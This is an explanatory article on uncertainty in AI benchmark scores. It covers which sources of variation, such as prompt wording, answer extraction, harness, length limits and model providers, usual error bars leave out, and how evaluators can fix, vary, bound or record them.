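# Unmodelled sources of variation in AI evaluations and how to bound them

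## What the error bar on an evaluation score leaves out

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most commonly, an evaluator gives a language model a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks), marks each answer and reports the average score. Developers publish these averages when they release a model, researchers use them to rank models, and companies and regulators use them as evidence about safety. Many reports give only the average, but others add an error bar, usually a 95% confidence interval, to show how far the score may lie from the value it estimates.

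An error bar covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation, which are usually the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. It usually leaves out the wording of the prompt, the cap on answer length, the rule for reading an answer and the machine that runs the model, all of which can also change the score.

### How an evaluation produces a score

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark. The *configuration* is everything an evaluator sets for a run besides the model and the items, including the prompt, sampling settings, hardware, time and length limits, and scoring rules. For an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, the configuration also includes the *harness*, the program that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its actions.

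In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their open-source evaluation library, lm-eval, scores a model. The library loads the items, writes each one into a prompt template, sends the prompt to the model, processes the output and computes a score. Every step requires a choice. On a multiple-choice item, for example, the evaluator can let the model write a reply and then search it for a letter using some rule of *answer extraction*, or can compute the probability that the model assigns to each option and take the most likely one as its answer. The second method puts long options at a disadvantage, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and falls as tokens are added. Some evaluators correct for length and some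 don't, and that decision alone can change which option counts as the model's answer.

The method of averaging can also change a score. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and Biderman and colleagues report that averaging over all its items, instead of averaging the 57 subject scores, shifts the result by several points.

### What the usual standard error counts

Once every answer counts as right or wrong, the score is the fraction p of the N items that the model got right, and the usual standard error is

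SE = √( p(1 − p) / N ).

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the interval extends nearly 8 points each way.

The formula assumes that the items are random draws from a much larger population of similar items that nobody has written down (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). The true score is the average the model would get on that whole population, and the standard error is the typical distance between the true score and the score on the items drawn.

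Part of that distance comes from difficulty: another draw of items would make an easier or a harder test. The rest comes from the model, which usually picks its words partly at random and may get an item right today and wrong tomorrow. Write x for the model's chance of getting a given item right and σ² for the variance of a single answer to that item. Miller splits the variance of the score accordingly:

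Var(score) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] ) / N,

where Var(x) is the spread of difficulty across items and E[σ²] is the average randomness of an answer. A single run already captures both, because each item enters it once, with one randomly produced answer. That is why p(1 − p) needs no extra term for the randomness.

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that items are independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks violate this assumption because they include several questions about the same passage. On one such benchmark, DROP, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

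### Error bars from reruns

Some evaluators run the same items several times and build the error bar from the spread between runs, called *rerun noise*. Because the model, items and configuration stay the same, this spread reflects only the randomness of the answers and does not include variation in difficulty between items.

The omitted variation can be large. Miller considers a hypothetical benchmark where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which gives Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. If it has 100 items and is run ten times, the standard error of the average score is 1.3 points when it counts only variation between reruns, and 3.2 points when it also counts the draw of items. With a hundred runs, these fall to 0.4 and 2.9 points.

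Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes an extreme case in which two models answer 100 true-or-false items with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Reruns would reproduce both scores exactly, but another 100 items could easily reverse the order, since the draw of items alone typically moves a score by 5 points. Wang calls rerun noise "prediction noise" and extends the term to variation from prompt format and answer extraction. A plain rerun holds both of those fixed, so the spread across reruns doesn't include the variation they cause.

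A rerun-only error bar is appropriate when only the items in the test matter. Wang's examples are a driving test with a published list of questions and a set of important open problems. Few benchmarks are like that. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises readers to treat rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty, and quotes OpenAI's warning that resampling attempts at fixed problems "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents, uses rerun-only intervals, which do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also counted the choice of tasks and of harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

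### Unmodelled factors, random error and systematic error

An *unmodelled factor* is a part of the configuration that can change the score but is left out when its error bar is calculated. One example is verbosity, or how wordy the model's output is. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix, with verbosity set to medium. For the system card, the technical report on the model, OpenAI ran the same benchmark at the highest verbosity the model had learned in training, and noted in the card that changing the verbosity can change results. The usual standard error for either score would not include this variation.

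The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines *random error* as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. This error shrinks when the evaluator samples its cause more often. OpenAI once gave its ChatGPT agent 16 tries at a simulated hacking exercise and recorded no successes. In a later round of 30 tries, the agent succeeded once. A system that succeeds once in 30 tries on average will fail 16 times in a row more than half the time, so the two results are compatible.

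*Systematic error*, or bias, pushes the score the same way each time, and repetition does not shrink it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Messing found a similar problem with MMLU. One of five prompts lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off partway. Scoring those replies as wrong would have lowered the result in every run with that prompt. As the JCGM points out, a systematic error can be corrected if its cause is known. An unknown error can remain in the score indefinitely.

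An *interaction* occurs when a factor's effect differs between items or between models. Biderman and colleagues tested several older open models on the science questions of the ARC Challenge benchmark, using two common prompt styles. Switching from a fill-in-the-blank style to MMLU's style raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is close to chance, so no single adjustment for prompt style could correct both scores.

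*Coverage* is how often intervals built in a given way contain the true value. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. But with one language model and one prompt as the judge, Messing measured 78% coverage for the usual interval on 2,000 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site that pits models' answers against each other.

### Why one prompt can be either kind of error

Prompt wording causes an error that is random across many evaluators using different prompts, but systematic within any one run. An evaluator could have worded the same request in many ways, so the chosen prompt is in effect a random draw from those wordings. Every item in the run then uses that prompt. If it happens to suit the model, it raises the average over all 1,000 items, and a rerun with the same prompt will raise it again by the same amount.

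NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, a guideline from the US standards institute, says that the nature of an uncertainty component depends on how the quantity enters the mathematical model of the measurement, so a "random" component can become "systematic" when the quantity is used differently. The design of an evaluation run can change the effect of prompts in this way. If the evaluator drew a fresh prompt for every item, helpful and unhelpful wordings would mix within the run, their effects would become part of the spread between items, and the usual standard error would include them with no change to the formula. If the evaluator wants to know only how the model does under one exact prompt, the effect of that prompt is not an error.

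### An invented example with 1,000 items

The numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 80% on 1,000 items under a single prompt. Its scores across all reasonable prompts would have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the true value is the average of those scores.

For a score of 80% on 1,000 items, the usual standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points. The choice of prompt adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Because the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the full standard error is √(1.26² + 2²) = 2.37 points. An evaluator who uses only the 1.26 reports a 95% interval of 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. That interval extends 1.05 full standard errors on each side of the score, but a 95% interval needs 1.96. If the total error is normally distributed, the reported interval misses the true value in about three evaluations out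 of ten.

A larger benchmark looks like the natural remedy, and it makes the coverage worse.

| Items | Usual standard error (points) | Full standard error (points) | Reach of nominal 95% interval (points) | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.00 | 4.47 | ±7.8 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 2.37 | ±2.5 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 2.04 | ±0.8 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 2.00 | ±0.2 | 10% |

The reason is visible in the formula for the full standard error with N items and V prompts:

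SE(full) = √( p(1 − p)/N + σ²(prompt)/V ).

N divides only the first term. With one prompt, the second term stays at (2 points)² however many items the evaluator uses. Increasing N from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the full standard error only from 2.37 to 2.04, but it shrinks the printed interval to a third of its former width, centred on the score for that one prompt. Messing uses a longer formula, with terms for judges, temperatures and interactions, and there too adding items doesn't reduce the terms that belong to prompts or judges alone.

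Using more prompts reduces the full standard error. If the evaluator divides the same 1,000 items among 20 prompts, 50 items to each, the error drops to 1.34 points without any extra model calls.

Averaging over prompts does not remove a constant bias. Suppose that in every run, whatever the prompt, the length limit cuts off about 30 answers that the model would have got right, so every score is 3 points too low. With one prompt, an interval built from the full standard error extends 4.6 points either way, which is wide enough to contain the true value about 75% of the time. With 20 prompts, it extends only 2.6 points and contains the true value about 39% of the time. Averaging has narrowed the interval around a value that is 3 points too low, much as adding items narrowed it around the score for one prompt. The bias would not show up in the spread among the 20 prompts, so the evaluator would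 have to read the outputs or raise the length limit to find it.

### Fixing a factor, varying it or bounding it

The easiest way to handle an unmodelled factor is to hold it fixed and say so, which limits the claim to what the evidence supports. "80% under this prompt, with this length limit" is a sound result, and the interval of 2.5 points is correct for it, but it is useful only to readers who care about that prompt and that limit. OpenAI's note on verbosity is a disclosure of this kind.

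To estimate how a model performs across prompts in general, an evaluator has to vary the prompt and measure the effect. This takes more runs, but the resulting variance can be included in the error bar. The method suits factors that are easy to swap, such as prompts and judge models (language models that score another model's output). No evaluator can vary every factor, and Messing recommends running a small pilot first, having found that one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance.

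Sometimes the evaluator can do neither, for instance when only the logs remain, but can often still bound the effect. Suppose the run in the invented example recorded 77%, and its logs show that the length limit cut off 30 answers. Counting all 30 as wrong gives 77%, and counting them all as right gives 80%. If the model had had room to finish those answers, its overall score would have been between 77% and 80%, whatever it wrote.

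## Deciding what the score should describe and listing what could change it

Whether an evaluator should fix a factor or vary it depends on what the score is meant to describe. A score can describe how a model performs under one stated configuration, on average across the configurations its users would choose, or at the best anyone can get it to do. These scores can be very different for the same model and items. The evaluator should pick one before the first run, because the choice determines which factors count as sources of error.

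### One prompt, an average of prompts or the best prompt

How an evaluator handles prompt wording depends on what the score should describe. If it describes performance under one stated configuration, the evaluator uses a single prompt and reports it with the score. If it describes average performance across users, the evaluator samples prompts that users would write and averages the scores. If it describes the model's best performance, the evaluator searches for the prompt on which the model scores highest. That search may miss a better prompt, in which case the score is too low.

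*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models on 39 tasks, with many rewordings of each instruction. When each model had its best instruction for finding a rhyme for a word, two small models, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B, tied for first with 74% correct. Averaged over all the instructions, they got 17% and 15%. The 74% is the relevant figure for a developer who builds an app around one fixed prompt, because the developer can choose the best one. The averages are a better guide for people who type requests in their own words, but still a rough one, because GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the rewordings and people write differently. The gap between best and average scores is probably smaller for current models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that wording typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks. Some benchmarks,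 such as *Evalita-LLM* (2025) for Italian, report both the best and the average score.

Both the average score across prompts and the best prompt's score can be estimated without running every prompt on every item. For OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average by giving each item one randomly chosen rewording and repeating the whole run 20 times. To find the best prompt, they tried all of the roughly 175 prompts on ten items, the top 100 on another ten, and the top ten on the rest.

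However, the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true score of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on a different set of 100 items. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so the highest will average about 59%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the winning prompt on new items.

The same choice arises for an agent's harness. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the most capable systems can do. Epoch AI uses consistent settings across models in the benchmarks it runs itself, but when it combines benchmarks to estimate the upper end of a model's capabilities, it takes the model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning settings and providers.

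### Comparable scoring and comparable generation

Searching for each model's best result can leave two models with different prompts, so evaluators need to decide what must stay the same for a fair comparison. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses this by separating the scoring of outputs from their generation. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

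The Network says scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. How strictly to standardise generation, which covers the prompt format and settings such as reasoning effort, depends on the goal. An evaluator measuring what each model can do may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits a model badly gives little evidence of what it could do with a better one.

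The same scoring rule can treat models unequally. An answer-extraction rule that looks for a letter on the last line will fail a model that habitually adds a closing remark, and the evaluator will notice only by counting extraction failures separately for each model. The Network allows evaluators to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, and asks them to check the grader for bias.

When evaluators tune a protocol, the Network asks them to document what they changed at each step, why, and how that affected the results. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final one. Without that history, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator tried 40 prompts on one model and two on another, since the final prompts would look equally reasonable.

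The Network also recommends tuning on different items from those used for the final score. It suggests two to five items for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. This split increases the standard error of the final score. Keeping a quarter of a 500-item benchmark for the final evaluation leaves 125 items, which doubles the standard error. Where similar tasks exist elsewhere, tuning on those avoids this increase.

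### Walking through a run

Agent evaluations have the most factors to list, but the Network's guidance largely leaves them to other documents. To make the list, the evaluator follows one item from the stored question to the printed score and names everything that affects it. Epoch AI divides this path into benchmark setup and model access. Benchmark setup covers the prompt, sampling settings, harness, execution environment and scoring. Model access covers the client software, any service that routes requests, the company that hosts the model, and the hardware and software that company uses.

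For each factor the evaluator then records five things:

- its setting in the run
- whether the evaluator fixed it, varied it or never examined it
- the likely direction of its effect
- whether it could affect models differently
- where the setting came from, if nobody chose it deliberately

Whether a factor makes a score too high or too low depends on what the score should describe. A one-hour time limit makes the score too low if it should describe the model's best performance, but causes no error if it should describe the model's performance with one hour per task. When comparing models, it also matters whether the factor affects them equally, because an equal loss cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Prompt effects often don't cancel. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a study in which prompt rankings agreed only weakly across models,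 with a coefficient of 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table below shows an invented run with real factors. An evaluator wants to know the best that each of two models can do on a benchmark of 500 software issues. For each issue, an agent edits the code and tests check the result.

| Factor | Setting in the run | Status | Likely effect on the score | Could it differ by model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
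| Tasks that ran | 488 of 500; the other 12 failed to start | Never examined | Either way | Yes, if different tasks failed |
| Prompt wording | Best of five, chosen on other tasks | Varied | Down, if a better one exists | Yes |
| Harness and tools | One open-source harness for both models | Fixed | Down, if another suits the model better | Yes |
| Temperature (randomness of word choice) | Library default | Never examined | Down, if another value works better | Yes |
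| Reasoning effort | "High" requested, no check that it arrived | Never examined | Down | Yes, if only one request got through |
| Length limit per reply | 32,000 tokens | Fixed | Down | Yes, wordy models lose more |
| Time limit per task | 60 minutes | Fixed | Down | Yes, slow models lose more |
| Processor and memory | Cloud default | Never examined | Down | Yes, if one model runs heavier programs |
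| Internet access | Open, so that agents can install software | Fixed | Up | Yes, if one model searches more |
| Model provider | Chosen by a routing service | Never examined | Down | Yes |
| Failed requests | Three retries, then counted as wrong | Fixed | Down | Yes, if one provider fails more often |
| Tests that check the fix | The benchmark's own | Fixed | Either way | Possibly |
| Repeat runs | Three per task, averaged | Varied | Either way | Yes, if one model is less consistent |

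Nine of the 13 factors push the score down if they have any effect, so their errors will add up instead of cancelling. The harness, the length limit and the time limit would not count as errors if the evaluator had wanted a score specific to them.

The evaluator should start with the five factors they never examined. They can settle some of these in minutes by looking up the default temperature and checking whether the same 12 tasks failed for both models. Missing tasks are a problem in practice. For example, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

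Published results help to rank the remaining rows. Epoch AI found that changing the harness shifted one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15%. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup can shift such scores by several points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The evaluator in the example should therefore look into processor and memory limits before small changes to the prompt.

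### Variants that change the task

An evaluator who varies a factor can accidentally change the task being tested. Human checkers rejected as incorrect 10% of the machine-written rewordings that Mizrahi and colleagues had collected for one benchmark, and about 16% for another. Removing these barely changed the ranking of models, and Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that evaluators can skip the check. That may be safe for rankings, but incorrect rewordings can still distort the score. If one rewording in ten asked for something different and earned no marks, a true average of 60% would come out as 54%.

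Internet access can have a larger effect. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the original dataset, or sites that republish parts of a problem. An agent that copies a published repair has not shown that it can repair the code. Scores with and without access then measure different abilities, so averaging them gives a number that measures neither. Before adding a variant, the evaluator should check whether a correct answer to the old version would still be correct and require the same skill.

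### Settings that nobody knew about

A list can only include factors that someone has noticed, and evaluators may not notice the many settings that their software fills in by default. For example, Epoch AI compared popular evaluation libraries on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, and found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0.

A model sometimes runs with different settings from the ones the evaluator chose. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss through the routing service OpenRouter at three levels of reasoning effort. Performance was the same at all three when Amazon Bedrock was the provider, because the setting never reached Bedrock correctly. Other providers cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised. In both cases, the evaluator's configuration file would still have shown the intended values.

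Changing a setting is a good way to check whether it is being applied. If the evaluator raises reasoning effort from low to high and the outputs don't get longer, the change probably didn't take effect. The Network recommends a broader check, in which evaluators run a few items first, compare the results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. A match is weaker evidence of a correct setup than it looks, because two errors can offset each other and a few items won't reveal small errors.

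Published scores may depend on settings that nobody wrote down. The technical reports for the Mistral and Llama models didn't specify which prompt style the developers had used for the ARC benchmark, so Biderman and colleagues tried to infer it by checking which of their own scores came closest to the published ones.

### Software updates that change a default

A factor can also change between two runs that look identical. The *Changelog* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) open-source evaluation software, lists an update that made four scorers use Python's casefold function for comparisons that ignore capital letters. Unlike simple lower-casing, casefold treats the German "ß" and "ss" as the same, so an update of this kind can cause an answer previously marked wrong to be marked right, without any change to the evaluator's own files.

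Updates to other software can also affect the score. UK AISI lists a fix for a fault in which streamed replies failed inside Inspect's sandbox after users installed a newer version of OpenAI's client library. An evaluator who tested one model before installing that version and another afterwards could have mistaken the fault for a difference between the models.

Benchmarks have versions too. Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed the time, processor and memory limits of its tasks, repaired some tasks and removed those that had become too easy. It produces fewer timeouts than 3.0, so the same model could score differently on the two versions. Evaluators can guard against the effects of version changes by keeping every component at the same version throughout a comparison and rerunning a few old items after any update.

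### Recovering a factor from the records

Good records let an evaluator examine a factor after the run, sometimes without calling the model again. The most useful records are the complete outputs for each item, which let the evaluator count the replies that hit the length limit, find refusals, and rescore everything under a different extraction rule. The lm-eval library of Biderman and colleagues has an option that saves outputs and per-item scores for this purpose.

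The Network recommends keeping the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the environment, and the logs of any judge model. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, all settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation code. Labels should distinguish debugging runs from final ones. Some software collects much of this automatically. According to UK AISI's *Eval Logs*, Inspect's log files hold the task, model, creation time and generation settings, as well as each item's input and output. UK AISI's *inspect log* documents a command that exports the run's configuration from such a file.

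People outside the evaluating organisation rarely have this much information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature, length limit or prompt template. The audit relied on a public database, so some evaluators may hold the missing values privately.

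Even complete outputs do not reliably show how much memory the machine had, or whether the provider had compressed the model by storing its numbers at lower precision. The evaluator has to record the machine's limits at the time of the run and ask the provider about compression.

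## Prompt wording, answer format and answer extraction

Published estimates of how much changing the prompt can change a score range from a fraction of a point to 76 points. They differ partly because some researchers altered only the punctuation around a question, others reworded the instructions, and others added typos to the question itself. The studies also scored replies differently, which matters because a new prompt often changes the format of a model's reply, and an extraction rule written for the old format can then mark correct answers as wrong.

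### Formatting that carries no meaning

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of formatting alone. One format puts "Passage:" before the text, then two vertical bars, then "Answer:" where the model should continue. Another might write the labels in capitals or replace the bars with a line break. To vary only such details, they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats from lists of separators, spacings, capitalisation styles and ways of numbering options.

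"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested five open models and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each task used ten prompt formats drawn at random, and the *spread* was the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 points. The often-quoted 76 points is the largest spread, from LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

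The spread between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of formats, because each extra format is another chance of an extreme score. An error bar needs a standard deviation, which can be estimated from the spread. For ten draws from a normal distribution, the spread averages 3.1 standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. With 100 formats, the same standard deviation would produce a spread of about 12 points.

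### Searching many prompts on a limited budget

Running 320 formats on 1,000 items takes 320,000 answers for a single task. Sclar and colleagues designed an algorithm, FormatSpread, that finds the approximate range with far fewer. It works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of formats from the grammar and set a budget of E answers.
2. Give each format a Beta distribution, a curve over its possible accuracies between 0 and 1. The curve starts as Beta(α, β) and becomes Beta(α + S, β + F) after S right and F wrong answers, so it narrows as answers come in.
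3. Draw one random value from every format's curve and pick the format with the highest value.
4. Run that format on a small batch of items it has not had yet, and update its curve.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until half the budget is gone.
6. Spend the other half searching for the lowest value in the same way, starting from the curves left by the first search.

Statisticians call this Thompson sampling. Formats that look extreme get most of the answers, but a format with little data is still tested occasionally because its curve is wide. With GPT-3.5, the search over 320 formats cost under $10 per task on average, and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals.

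FormatSpread finds the two ends of the range, but most evaluators also need to know how scores are distributed between them. Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluation on many prompts, which takes many model runs if every prompt has to run on every item. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of scores from fewer runs. The evaluator sets up a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each item, and fills in a small share of the cells by running those prompts on those items. PromptEval then fits a statistical model in which prompts vary in helpfulness and items in difficulty, and uses it to predict the empty cells. The average of each row estimates the score under that prompt.

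On several popular benchmarks, PromptEval accurately estimated performance across hundreds of prompts using only as many evaluations as two to four single-prompt runs. Evaluators can use these estimates to find the median score across prompts, or the score that 95% of prompts exceed. The estimates describe only the prompts included in the analysis, and Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

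### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates differed in how they asked for the answer and in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers.

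Hua and colleagues scored four open models on the multiple-choice benchmarks by two methods. Log-likelihood scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model writes nothing. In the other method, the model writes a reply and a judge model compares it with the correct answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when the judge model scored the replies.

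That comparison changes both how the model answers and how the evaluators score it. It shows that log-likelihood scores can depend heavily on the template, but it can't show how often an extraction rule misreads written answers, since log-likelihood scoring involves none. Sclar and colleagues provide some evidence on written answers. They used probabilities for their main results, and found even larger spreads when they checked whether the model's output began with the expected answer.

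Scoring written answers with a rule can give results about as stable across templates as using a judge. Hua and colleagues found this on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with a rule that simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent. A judge can also add variation. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.0 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging itself.

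### Similar averages, different correct answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions got the same mark, right or wrong, under every template. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The template therefore affected whether the model answered correctly on more than a quarter of the questions, and this result didn't depend on an extraction rule.

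These figures are compatible with the small standard deviation under the judge. On ARC-Challenge, the mark changed at least once for 14% of the questions, which would be 140 questions in a test of 1,000. If each of those 140 had an even chance of being right under any given template, independently of the others, gains and losses would mostly cancel. The score would then have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured.

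A prompt can change which questions a model gets right without changing its average score much. This interaction between prompts and questions affects the average less as the number of questions grows, and the usual standard error already includes it, unlike a shift across the whole benchmark. When evaluators describe a model as sensitive to prompts, they should say which of these effects they measured.

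### Rewording and damaging the question

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of change to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and compared each resulting score with the score on the original questions. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both run with minimal reasoning.

For each group of changes, the table gives the largest drop in score from any one change and the average drop across all the changes. Romanou and colleagues report the largest drops in their main results, and the averages are calculated from their detailed results. All figures are in points, averaged over the six benchmarks, and a negative figure means that the score rose.

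| Group of changes | Opus 4.5, largest drop | Opus 4.5, average drop | GPT-5, largest drop | GPT-5, average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level noise (6 changes, such as typing errors and stray spaces) | 6.49 | 3.22 | 9.32 | 5.53 |
| Padding (3 changes, such as quotation marks at both ends) | 1.87 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Added context (3 changes, such as a persona) | 1.56 | 1.04 | 4.75 | 4.28 |
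| Paraphrase (3 changes) | 0.38 | 0.13 | 5.66 | 5.01 |

The largest drop is a poor estimate of the effect of a typical change, because it is the worst result, selected after the fact. It also tends to be bigger in larger groups, since six changes offer more chances of a bad result than three. For Opus 4.5, the largest drop from padding was 1.87 points, even though the three padding changes together slightly raised the score.

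The word-level changes are severe. The default setting for typing errors gives every word a 50% chance of containing one, and few users would make that many. A judge model checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes and found only five that had lost information needed to answer the question, for instance because "greater than" had been split. Still, a question with half its words misspelled is harder to read, so a lower score on it doesn't mean the score for clean questions is wrong.

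Paraphrasing is closer to what another evaluator might do. It barely changed Opus 4.5's score, but GPT-5 lost about 5 points under each of the three kinds of paraphrase. That loss may have little to do with paraphrasing. GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under each of twelve very different changes, including extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2. Such a uniform loss could come from a difference in how the runs were set up, or from GPT-5 doing badly on any altered text. Repeating the original condition several times would help to separate these explanations. The loss also depended heavily on the benchmark. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's largest paraphrase drop ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

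### What a share of the variance means

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the changes. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the item and P the change applied to it. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ].

The first term is the variation in difficulty, which is how much the share of versions the model gets right varies from item to item. The second term is the variation within items, which is large when the model gets the same item right in some versions and wrong in others. The "brittleness" score is the second term divided by the total. It was around one half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

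Romanou and colleagues ran each version of an item once, so the second term also contains rerun noise. If a model gets an item right half the time by chance, it will get some versions right and others wrong even if the wording has no effect. They therefore treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of the changes.

A benchmark score can be stable even when the brittleness score is high. Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 items right in a random half of the item's versions. All of the variance lies within items, so the brittleness score is 100%. Yet the benchmark score has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points between versions, because the changes in individual answers largely cancel. An evaluator who wants to widen an error bar needs the variation between average scores under different prompts, which Messing estimates separately from the interaction between prompts and items.

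### Answers that never reached the scorer

Some of the score drops in *Brittlebench* seem to come from missing answers. Models had to put their chosen letter inside a special tag, and the scoring program ignored everything outside it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% when the prompts included worked examples and had quotation marks at both ends. A confused model that still picks a letter should score about as well as guessing, which is roughly 20–25% on these benchmarks. A result so far below chance suggests that many replies had no letter in the tag.

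In the main results of Romanou and colleagues, typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points. In a separate analysis that left out questions whose answers the program could not extract, the loss was 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it. The score on the original questions was also much higher, at 92–93% instead of 79%. Some of the difference between the two analyses may arise because the separate one pooled all questions, which gave large benchmarks more weight. But the model still lost over 2 points when every answer could be extracted, so the model itself was worse at answering questions with damaged text.

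In Messing's test of MMLU, a single prompt could have distorted the estimate of how much variance comes from prompts. Four of the five prompts gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all the prompt-related terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Only the fifth did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and scoring its cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%. Messing excluded this prompt because it broke a rule that all variants must ask for the same answer format.

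For example, if four prompts each scored 84.5% and a fifth scored 60%, the standard deviation across the five would be 11 points, entirely because of the fifth. Adding another 20 normal prompts would lower the standard deviation, but reading a few of the replies to the fifth prompt would show why its score was low.

### Separating the model's errors from the scorer's

To check whether scoring causes an effect, an evaluator can keep the model's replies and rescore them with a better rule or by hand. Since the replies are the same, any change in the score comes from the scoring. Differences between prompts that remain after careful scoring are the prompt's effect on the model. Rescoring can't recover an answer that was cut off, so the evaluator has to rerun those items with a higher length limit.

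By this standard, the 28-point standard deviation for Gemma-2 mostly reflects log-likelihood scoring, and the 70% in Messing's test reflects a missing instruction combined with a length limit. The changed answers that people confirmed in Hua and colleagues' study come from the model, as does Opus 4.5's remaining loss on damaged text. In a further example from coding, Romanou and colleagues applied their word-level changes to HumanEval, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied the damage, such as stray spaces from split words, into their programs, which then failed to run. The scorer was right to fail these programs, although their logic was often intact.

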